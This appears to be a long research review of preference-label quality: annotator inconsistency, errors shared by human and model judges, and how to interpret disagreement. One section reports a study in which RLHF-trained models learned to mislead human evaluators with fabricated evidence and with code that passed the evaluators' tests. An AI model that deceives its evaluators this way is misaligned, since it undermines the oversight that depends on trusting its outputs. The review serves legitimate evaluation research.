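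If all 150 prompts were included, 17 is 11% of them. The paper's main text gives 18.6%, which is close to the share for the 17 and the 11 combined. The simulation also doesn't include a comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would change some labels too.

The more serious difficulty is how the study measured inconsistency here. It didn't use repeated prompts. Instead, it grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy, and calculated

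$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance for random prompts scored by the same person}}$$

Suppose two annotators each have an overall variance of 900. One gives five privacy prompts scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which have a variance of 1,000 and an inconsistency of about 1.1. The other gives the same prompts 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, which have an inconsistency of about 0.07. The first annotator looks far less consistent, but may have noticed that some prompts were much worse than others. Li and colleagues chose the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator's scores should vary.

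In one of the paper's main findings, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes labels more permissive. Another possible explanation is that people who rate nearly everything on a sensitive theme as very harmful have both high averages and low variance within the theme. Removing the less consistent annotators would then make the labels stricter but not necessarily better. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

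Actual repeats would be a better basis for filtering, and they aren't expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. That many repeats is enough to catch people who answer at random, but not people who are occasionally careless. Adding reworded questions brings the extra cost to 15–25%. Finding out whether people read "helpful" differently adds 50% or more, because it requires interviews and annotators from several groups.

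### Whether agreement above chance shows a common signal

One reply to both arguments is that people agree too often for preferences to be arbitrary. In *TaP* (2025), for example, people compared 300 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, and agreed nearly 80% of the time. If every label depended on individual taste or a passing whim, agreement would be close to chance.

This refutes the claim that no pair has a better response, which few people make, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that many pairs don't have one. If people always agreed on the clear pairs in *TaP* and chose at random among the three options on the rest, 80% agreement would be consistent with 30% of pairs having no common preference. On the same assumption, the summarisation researchers' 73% agreement on two-way choices in 2020 would be consistent with 54%.

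But 73% agreement would also result if every pair had a favourite that 84% of people preferred. Neither the agreement rate nor a third label for each pair can distinguish these possibilities, but a fourth label can. If 54% of pairs were coin flips and people always agreed on the others, four independent annotators would split two against two on 20% of pairs. If every pair had an 84% favourite, they would split evenly on only 11%. A developer could learn a lot about how common divided pairs are by collecting four labels on each of a few hundred pairs.

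Some figures that look like strong agreement are weak evidence that annotators are responding to a common signal. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas and could declare ties. Two people gave the same label only 44% of the time but chose opposite winners only 10% of the time, so they avoided contradicting each other on 90% of comparisons. If half of all labels were ties, people answering at random would avoid contradiction 87.5% of the time and give the same label 37.5% of the time. The published agreement rates are compatible with anything from 23% to 67% of the labels being ties.

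### Whether training and ranking need one decision per pair

A more practical reply is that developers need a winner for each pair, even if people are divided. An assistant can send a user only one response, and a ranking has to put one model first.

Training data doesn't strictly need a single label for each pair. The Bradley–Terry formula works with probabilities, so a reward model can learn that 60% of people prefer response A. The best fit scores A higher than B by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. Someone still has to decide later how to handle the disagreement, because an assistant trained to maximise the score will favour A for everybody, including the 40% who prefer B. Keeping the 60/40 split in the data lets the developer make that decision deliberately, for instance by adapting the response to the user.

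A developer can use majority labels to settle disputed pairs without treating them as an answer key for grading annotators. The majority vote provides a decision, but it doesn't make the losing label an error, just as an election produces one winner without showing that everyone who voted for another candidate was mistaken.

Models can be ranked without a winner for every pair, and forcing annotators to choose can distort the ranking. Suppose two models are compared on 100 pairs. Each wins half of the 60 clear pairs, and either choice is reasonable on the other 40. If annotators always pick the longer response on those 40, the model that writes longer responses wins 70% of all comparisons. If they can instead record that either choice is reasonable, and this counts as half a win for each model, both models score 50%.

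## Whether annotators who agree can be wrong together

Annotators can be wrong about a pair only if it has a correct label. For those pairs, agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that annotators' errors are independent. Testing for independence requires tasks where researchers know the right answer and the annotators don't.

### How shared errors change the meaning of agreement

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. The same formula works for any two annotators. If they are wrong on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the items, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

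$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. On two-way choices, every joint error also counts as agreement. For two annotators who are each right 80% of the time:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Agreement rate | Share of agreed labels that are wrong |
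|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 81% | 13% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 100% | 20% |

The annotators are equally accurate in every row, but their agreement becomes a less reliable sign of accuracy as it rises. Someone who saw 81% agreement and assumed independent errors would estimate their accuracy at 89%. How far agreement can be trusted therefore depends on how strongly annotators' errors are correlated in practice.

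### People who are misled in the same direction

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people on two tasks with answer keys. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage several thousand words long and argued for its answer. Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups judged output from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced it.

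Training made people approve more of the answers but barely changed how many were right:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
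| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the second row, people did worse than a coin flip on a choice between two answers. The trained model had become better at inventing convincing evidence, and its faulty programs could pass every test the students wrote. Carelessness doesn't explain the errors. A correct verdict on a passage question paid twice as much as a wrong one, and people used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so most of these annotators would have passed an attention check.

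Hiring more annotators might not have helped. If each annotator has a 70% chance of accepting a wrong answer, and all the wrong answers are equally convincing, a majority of three annotators will accept 78% of them.

The models were small even for 2024, and the training has since been criticized. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable during training. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. A model trained this way can learn little except how to sound right, because it usually can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model in the setting from the first row, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Wen and colleagues replied,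 in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that such truncation is common and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

The criticism is convincing about ordinary training, and Wen's results shouldn't be used to estimate how often such training produces misleading answers. The criticism matters less for annotator accuracy, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, in which people did have the passage in front of them and still accepted most of the wrong answers.

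Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied tone, a simpler cause of shared mistakes. They had language models write 1,500 responses, with instructions in some cases to sound authoritative and in others to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers marked the errors in each response, and the researchers themselves carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

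The crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the response was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses with no instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. In a separate group's ratings, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, although good responses may also sound more confident. The researchers knew their own hypothesis when they checked the errors, which weakens the comparison somewhat. The models are now obsolete, but the bias is in the readers, and there is no obvious reason why it would have gone away.

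Agreement gave little warning. On an earlier set of responses, annotators' agreement on factual errors had an AC1 of 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good. (AC1 is also generous when one label is rare, as errors often are.)

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) later found a similar bias in fact-checking. It compared crowd workers' ratings of how truthful statements were with experts' ratings. In three of four batches, the workers mostly erred by rating statements as more truthful than the experts did.

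### Nine models with about two votes

The most detailed measurement for models comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which used a panel of nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items, and each item's reference label was the majority label of 100 people.

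The study recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two models' errors. On MNLI the average correlation $\bar\phi$ was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics then converts a panel of $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

The panel would count as nine votes with no correlation and as one with perfect correlation. Adding judges soon makes little difference, because the effective number of votes can never exceed $1/\bar\phi$, which is about 2.6 here. Five of the nine models already give 1.96 effective votes on average.

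Averaging evaluators' scores removes little bias when their biases are strongly correlated. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which twelve evaluators have biases with a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it cuts random noise to 29% of one evaluator's. The averaged scores would be very steady but almost as biased as one evaluator's.

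To measure how much this reduces accuracy, the study simulated nine judges with the same error rates as the real ones but who voted independently. It ran the simulation separately for items people found easy, medium and hard, so that shared difficulty wouldn't count as shared bias. It also ran the nine models on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, which has its own answer key.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench pairs |
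|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy if votes were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Shortfall, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

All nine models gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Nine judges making independent errors would have been right on 99.99% of the items they agreed on. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one model disagreed. But a developer who didn't check the unanimous items would have accepted 29 wrong labels.

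Dawid–Skene, which assumes independent errors, recovered about a tenth of the shortfall on AlphaNLI and none on the other datasets. Weighting the models by their accuracy, which requires an answer key, did no better. On three of the four datasets, the best single model beat every tested method of combining the votes, but identifying that model also requires an answer key.

The main weakness of the study is that it uses the most common human label as the correct answer for the first three datasets. The study also deliberately drew a third of the items from those people disagreed on most. All nine models were counted as wrong on 51 MNLI items, but in 22 of these the winning human label had less than half of the 100 votes. It's hard to call a model mistaken for siding with a large minority. The 22-point shortfall therefore includes both shared errors and shared readings of ambiguous sentences.

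This objection applies less to two other results. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the models still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, whose answer key doesn't come from a vote of 100 people, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44. The 6.8-point shortfall is the more relevant one for preference data.

The study also estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people because a human label counts as an error only when it differs from the majority label of the 100 people. If most of them made the same mistake, that mistake became the reference label.

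### Newer models and mixed panels

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and better models may not share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong on a multiple-choice question had picked the same wrong answer, using more than 350 models from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

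Random choice is a weak baseline, because a good exam question includes a tempting wrong answer that would also attract people answering independently. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend, since accurate models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Neither point makes the models' agreement more trustworthy when the key is right.

More recent models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

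*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested models from autumn 2026 on 5,003 judgements of whether a response met some criterion. It compared language models with two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Despite this difference in design, the language models usually shared the decision models' most confident errors. When the decision model Jev made such errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

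These errors are disagreements with human labels, and a label is most likely to be wrong where several models confidently contradict it. Rao and Callison-Burch add that most of the models scored responses lower than people did, which could reflect an unstated convention about how to use the scale. So 96.0% is probably too high as an estimate of shared mistakes, though many labels would have to be wrong to bring it down to 50%.

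A common remedy for shared errors is to build the panel from different companies' models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Mixing families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors, so a modest reduction is easily cancelled if the model from another family is also less accurate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the pair with the most similar errors was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies.

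*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its system combined three small models, and drawing them from different families made their consensus more informative. However, the system learned when to rely on that consensus from a few thousand labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that agreement is enough to establish accuracy without ground truth.

Under this formula, higher accuracy can reduce shared errors even if it brings more correlation. Two annotators with 20% error rates and a correlation of 0.4 are both wrong on 10.4% of pairs. If their error rates fell to 5% while the correlation rose to 0.6, they would both be wrong on 3.1%. Better models would then give fewer wrong unanimous labels, but checking only for disagreement would miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

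### How people and models come to share errors

A panel of people and models should be less likely to agree on a wrong label than a panel of models alone, if people and models make different mistakes. There are three reasons to doubt that they always do.

Models learn from human preferences, including mistaken ones. In a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, Ai and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on some of their human comparisons and tested it on others, with ties allowed. Its accuracy at predicting the human label rose from 36.5% to 55.8% when the advertisements were unmarked, and from 40.3% to 50.5% when they were marked as sponsored. This training does not distinguish tastes from errors. Hosking and colleagues found tentative signs that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, had inherited such errors. It sounded more assertive than other models with the same rated quality,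 but the models also differed in other ways.

Inheritance is far from complete, though. Before any such training, seven of the eight leading models in the advertising study put the advertisement at the end whether or not it was marked, while people preferred the end only for marked ones. On a scale where the four positions' scores add up to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the end position 0.85 for marked advertisements and people gave it 0.36. A human annotator would help expose a bias like this.

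People and models can also respond to the same surface features, and length is a well-known example. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants rated a human's and an AI's annotations as about equally accurate sentence by sentence. But 43.9% preferred the AI's annotations overall and 23.4% preferred the human's, apparently because of their style and structure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lower score on LLMBar's polished but wrong answers suggests that models have a similar weakness.

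Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. A person and a model are each wrong on 5% of those pairs and on 35% of the pairs where the shorter response is better, so each is 80% accurate overall. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, both will be wrong on 6.25% of all pairs, compared with 4% if their errors were fully independent. Studies that test people and models on different items can't measure this overlap, because both must judge the same pairs.

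The third route is more direct, because some human annotators use a model to do the labelling. Sometimes the employer arranges this by having people correct a model's labels. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested this with tables of emissions data and found that people had a weak tendency to leave the AI's errors uncorrected. People who liked AI less were more accurate, because they let fewer errors through. The task was objective, and people could check each entry. They have less to check against when they label preference pairs, so they may defer to the model more.

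Secret copying can distort an evaluation badly even if it leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose that people and a model are each right on 80% of pairs, with independent errors, but people paste in that model's answer on a random 30% of pairs:

| | No copying | 30% copied |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 68% | 71% |
| A person and the model agree | 68% | 78% |
| Model's accuracy, estimated from two people and the model | 80% | 93% |

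The model now appears to agree with people more than they agree with each other, which is the usual argument for replacing them, but nobody's accuracy has changed. The last row uses the three-annotator formula, which fails here because it assumes independence.

Annotators can also share errors because they lack the same information. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined four systems that searched companies' annual reports for thresholds in loan agreements. Other models then checked a sample by reading the full reports. They confirmed the threshold in 138 of the 140 reports where all four systems had reported one, but found one in 16 of the 220 where all four had reported none. All four systems missed the threshold in an estimated one in eight of the reports that had one. In all 16 reports with a missed threshold, the clause was absent from the material the systems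 were given, so a more diverse panel given the same material would probably have missed it too. Preference annotators have the same problem whenever a response cites a source that none of them can open.

### Measuring shared errors in a dataset

These correlations come from particular tasks and annotators, so a developer can't simply apply 0.39 to a new dataset. The developer also can't find the right value by studying the labels more closely. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without an outside reference or a further assumption, judges' scores and disagreements cannot identify an error they all share, because adding the same error to every judge's score leaves their disagreement unchanged.

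What would settle the question is a set of checkable pairs, mixed in so that annotators don't recognise them, and a count of how often annotators are wrong on the same ones. Suppose a developer hides 500 such pairs, and a human and a model each get 100 wrong. Independent errors would put about 20 pairs in both lists. If 52 pairs are in both, the formula gives a correlation of

$$\rho = \frac{0.104 - 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4$$

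and about 13% of the labels on which the two agree are wrong. Their separate accuracy scores, both 80%, would reveal none of this. The set has to be fairly large. With 50 pairs, the same correlation would produce about five joint errors instead of two, and independent annotators would reach five or more about 5% of the time.

The developer can also look for the cause of joint errors by varying one feature at a time. If the correct response is the shorter one in half of the hidden pairs, annotators who share a preference for longer responses will make most of their joint errors in that half. If the human were copying a model, the joint errors would be spread evenly across both halves, and the human would repeat that model's mistakes more than other models'.

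The answer key must not share the annotators' errors. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) deals with answer keys that do, and names a shared base model or preference training as plausible reasons for models to make the same errors. A key written by a model is therefore a poor choice for testing similar models.

Like any gold items, the hidden pairs also have to resemble the rest of the data. Where possible, the developer should take ordinary prompts from the dataset and plant a checkable flaw, such as an invented quotation, in one response. This method still measures shared errors only on flaws that someone can check.

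For ordinary pairs, an expert can review a random sample, including pairs on which everyone agreed. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed only disagreements, 46 items on which models had contradicted the human labels, and found that the human label was often wrong. Correcting those items would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. But the study rightly calls that conclusion premature, because nobody had checked for human errors among items where the models and people agreed.

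A developer without correct answers to check against can still prove that two models share some errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted on their datasets.

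The same idea works for preference pairs if each annotator sees the responses in both orders. Two annotators who pick the left response both times must both be wrong in one of the orders, provided the pair has a correct label. If this happens on 10% of pairs, at least 5% of all judgements are shared errors. But the check finds only errors that depend on position, so it misses errors caused by a shared preference for longer responses.

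## What disagreement between human and model labels consists of

If a human and a model disagree about a preference pair with one correct label, exactly one of them is wrong. Neither is wrong if both responses are reasonable choices. If they agree on 70% of pairs, the other 30% could be all model errors, all human errors, or all matters of taste. Developers who validate a model against human labels count the disagreements as model errors in all three cases.

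In some disagreements, one annotator declares a tie and the other picks a winner. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same label as a human on 64% of comparisons and chose the opposite winner on 10%, so nearly three-quarters of their disagreements were of this kind. The researchers showed the model each pair of research ideas in both orders and recorded a tie when its two verdicts conflicted, so a tie didn't always mean that it rated the ideas equally. A model that always picked the idea shown first would have tied on every pair.

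### Slips and stable differences

Repeated pairs make it possible to estimate how much disagreement comes from inconsistency. Suppose annotators agree with themselves on 85% of repeated pairs and with each other on 70%. A simple model assumes that each annotator has a stable choice on every pair but gives the other label by accident with probability $s$. Annotators repeat a label if they slip neither time or both times, so their self-agreement is

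$$R = (1-s)^2 + s^2$$

With $R = 0.85$, $s$ is about 0.08. Two annotators with the same stable choices would disagree with each other on 15% of pairs, as often as each disagrees with themselves. By this measure, slips account for half of the 30% disagreement.

Let $C$ be the share of pairs on which the two annotators' stable choices coincide. Their agreement rate $A$ then satisfies

$$2A - 1 = (2R - 1)(2C - 1)$$

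This gives $2C - 1 = 0.4/0.7$, so the stable choices coincide on about 79% of pairs. They differ on 21% rather than 15% because a slip sometimes makes two people with different opinions agree. Removing slips would therefore reduce disagreement from 30% to 21%.

The calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally likely for every annotator and pair. It also assumes that annotators neither change their minds nor remember their first label.

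The least realistic assumption is that annotators are equally likely to slip on every pair, because people waver more on close pairs. Suppose instead that each annotator has a firm choice on 70% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, which also gives 85% self-agreement. If they all waver on the same pairs, their firm choices agree 79% of the time, as before. If each wavers on an unrelated set of pairs, the figure is 91%.

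A deterministic model never slips in this sense. Suppose a human with 85% self-agreement agrees with such a model on 70% of pairs. The human's slips alone would produce only 8 percentage points of the 30% disagreement, and the human's and model's stable choices would match on 74% of pairs.

Human inconsistency also limits how well any model can score. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had rated one response "much better" preferred it again three days later 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". By the same arithmetic, a model that knew every participant's stable choice would match only about 85% of the "much better" labels. A language model judge matched 59.6% of those labels and the team's own reward model matched 72.8%, so up to 15 points of the judge's apparent 40% error rate could come from the participants' inconsistency. The 85% limit is estimated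 from 46 repeated comparisons, so it is uncertain, with a range of roughly 70% to 90%.

In that study, participants chose which answer to their own question they would rather receive, so they could hardly be wrong except by a slip. In most preference data, annotators can be wrong in other ways, and a stable difference between a human and a model may be a persistent mistake by either one.

### Asking annotators to review their own reasons

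One way to separate mistakes from defensible choices is to have annotators explain their labels and review the explanations later. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The annotators could give an item several labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they read everyone's reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and marked which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if the people who had given it rejected all their own reasons for it.

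For example, one text says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. An annotator first said that this contradicts the claim that they can cost as much as $5, because the text says cents and not dollars. On review, the same annotator rejected this reason, presumably because the text gives only the lowest price.

The annotators had given 878 different labels to the 500 items, and 129 of these labels (15%) failed this review. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but an average of 1.5 different labels per item remained, so much of the disagreement was between labels that annotators still defended. The annotators might also have dropped some defensible labels after reading other people's reasons.

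In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed the same labels under two definitions of error. The odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous items when it meant departing from the consensus, but about a third lower when it meant a label that the annotator later rejected. We would expect this if many departures from the consensus were reasonable readings. But the ninefold difference is partly circular, because the researchers used the labels to decide which items were ambiguous. The four annotators also differed greatly in how readily they rejected their own labels, so these rejections partly reflect how self-critical each annotator was.

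A developer could use this method on preference pairs by collecting a reason from both the human and the model, then showing the human both reasons a month later without saying who gave which. If the human accepts both reasons, either choice is probably defensible. If they reject their own, their first label was probably a mistake. The method misses errors that annotators still believe. Someone who prefers a response because it includes a link will accept that reason again unless the other reason mentions that the link is dead.

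### Texts that divide both people and models

If disagreement came only from random slips, it would be spread evenly across items. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether people and models disagree about the same texts. They took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text discusses gun control, and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen language models and three human coders labelled the texts using the same written instructions. The coders were the authors, all PhD students trained in political science, who did not discuss the texts as they worked.

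Agreement between models and people followed agreement between people:

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Average alpha between coders and each model, except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match one coder when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match one coder when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

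The last two rows compare each model with a coder who did not help sort the texts, which avoids the selection effect that He et al. found on contested items. Models were clearly more likely to disagree with a coder about texts that divided the other two coders. They also disagreed more with each other about texts that divided the coders.

Nakamura and colleagues reasonably conclude that a disagreement with a human label shouldn't automatically count as a model error. But only about a third of the disagreements between a model and a coder were on texts that split the other two coders. This estimate combines the match rates in the table with how often the other two coders split, which was on about 13% of texts in the first group of studies and 25% in the second. The other two coders agreed on the remaining texts. Some of those texts may still be ambiguous, since two people can agree by chance,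 but on others the model or the remaining coder probably made a mistake.

A text can also be hard without being ambiguous. Students who mark one another's long division will disagree mostly about the hardest problems, yet each problem has one right answer. So even if people and models struggle with the same texts, that doesn't show that both labels are defensible.

Changing the instructions gives better evidence. For one task with low agreement, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions, rules about what to include and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions. Unclear rules had evidently caused much of the disagreement. However, the coders wrote the new rules after labelling the same texts once, so they may have settled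 how to label particular texts while drafting the rules.

The authors did the coding themselves, which is a weakness because they knew what the study was testing. They therefore asked five subject experts to label 40 texts from two of the studies. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where models agreed most, and 60% on those where models agreed least. The authors' own agreement rates were the same. The sample is small, but the result makes it less likely that the pattern comes from the authors' expectations or lack of expertise.

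The study also included 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the coders less than recent models did. On the 40 expert-labelled texts, the crowd workers agreed with each other 60% of the time on the easy texts and 66% on the contested ones. Careless labelling would produce this pattern, because careless mistakes happen on easy texts too. Across all 14 studies, though, crowd workers disagreed more on the contested texts.

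These tasks all came with a written definition, which most preference annotators don't have. A clearer definition can settle whether a text discusses gun control. Clearer instructions could also settle the election pair by telling annotators whether honesty matters more than usefulness, but writing them would mean deciding what the developer wants, not finding out which response is better.

### What people disagree about in preference data

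Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets with several human labels per pair. Annotators had diverging preferences, meaning that they disagreed about the winner and at least one preference was more than slight, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned each one or more causes, including:

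| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes. The examples support this. In one, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. The prompt doesn't show which the user wanted.

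The percentages are weaker evidence, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the annotators. They also examined only pairs with diverging preferences. If 40% of all pairs differ noticeably in length, finding such a difference in 38% of the disputed pairs doesn't show that length caused the disputes. The researchers could have tested this by comparing the disputed pairs with a sample on which annotators agreed.

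A model judge can be biased even on pairs where people disagree and neither choice is necessarily wrong. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner on 74% of the disputed MultiPref pairs, about as often as on pairs where people agreed. When one response complied with a risky request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Together, such choices would raise the ranking of models that refuse less.

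How researchers ask the question also affects who disagrees with whom. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 preference pairs, with two students labelling each pair. The students rated each response on its own, from 1 to 5, and at another time compared the two responses directly.

Neither rating responses separately nor comparing them directly produced clearly better agreement. Two students who compared the same responses gave the same label on 59% of pairs, counting "no preference" as a label. A single student's comparison matched the preference implied by their own ratings on 60%. Changing the format therefore reduced exact agreement about as much as changing the person, although students reversed themselves less often (12% of pairs) than they contradicted each other (19%). A human and a model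 may disagree only because one rated the responses separately and the other compared them.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also conclude that very few items are ambiguous regardless of format. They called an item ambiguous if its two annotators' scores were at least three points apart, and the ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only 25%. This is weak evidence because each item had only two annotators. The overlap would also be 25% if the same half of the items were ambiguous in both formats and each had a one-in-four chance of producing a large difference. If ambiguity in the two formats were unrelated, the overlap would be about 11%.

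The language models in this study disagreed about different items than the students did, which is the opposite of what Nakamura and colleagues found. But the models had at most about eight billion parameters, and in the main test the researchers inferred each model's preference from how predictable the text was to that model, instead of asking it to judge the responses. The 2026 result is better evidence about current models, though it isn't about preferences.

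Sometimes the human label is the more doubtful one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user's claims. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena tended to prefer the response that agreed more, and its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values, the margin was slightly negative. A model that favours responses correcting the user would therefore appear to make many errors on the first dataset and few on the second, even if its judgement were equally good on both.

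### Reviewing disputed pairs

The most direct way to find out whether the human or the model is right is to have someone else review the disputed pairs, ideally without knowing who gave which label. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used blinded human reviewers to check benchmark labels that the decision model Jev or the language model GPT-6 contradicted. On 69 disputed items from JudgeBench, whose questions have checkable answers, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one.

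Reviews are less decisive when the answer depends on judgement. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a stronger model blindly regraded 25 proofs that three model judges had passed and a human had failed. It agreed with the human on 15 and with the judges on 10. The scoring scale caused many disagreements of this kind. In 32 of 45 cases, the human had given the proof 4 or 5 out of 7, but the judges could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7. A judge that assessed a proof as mostly right but with gaps had to round its score to a clear pass or a clear fail.

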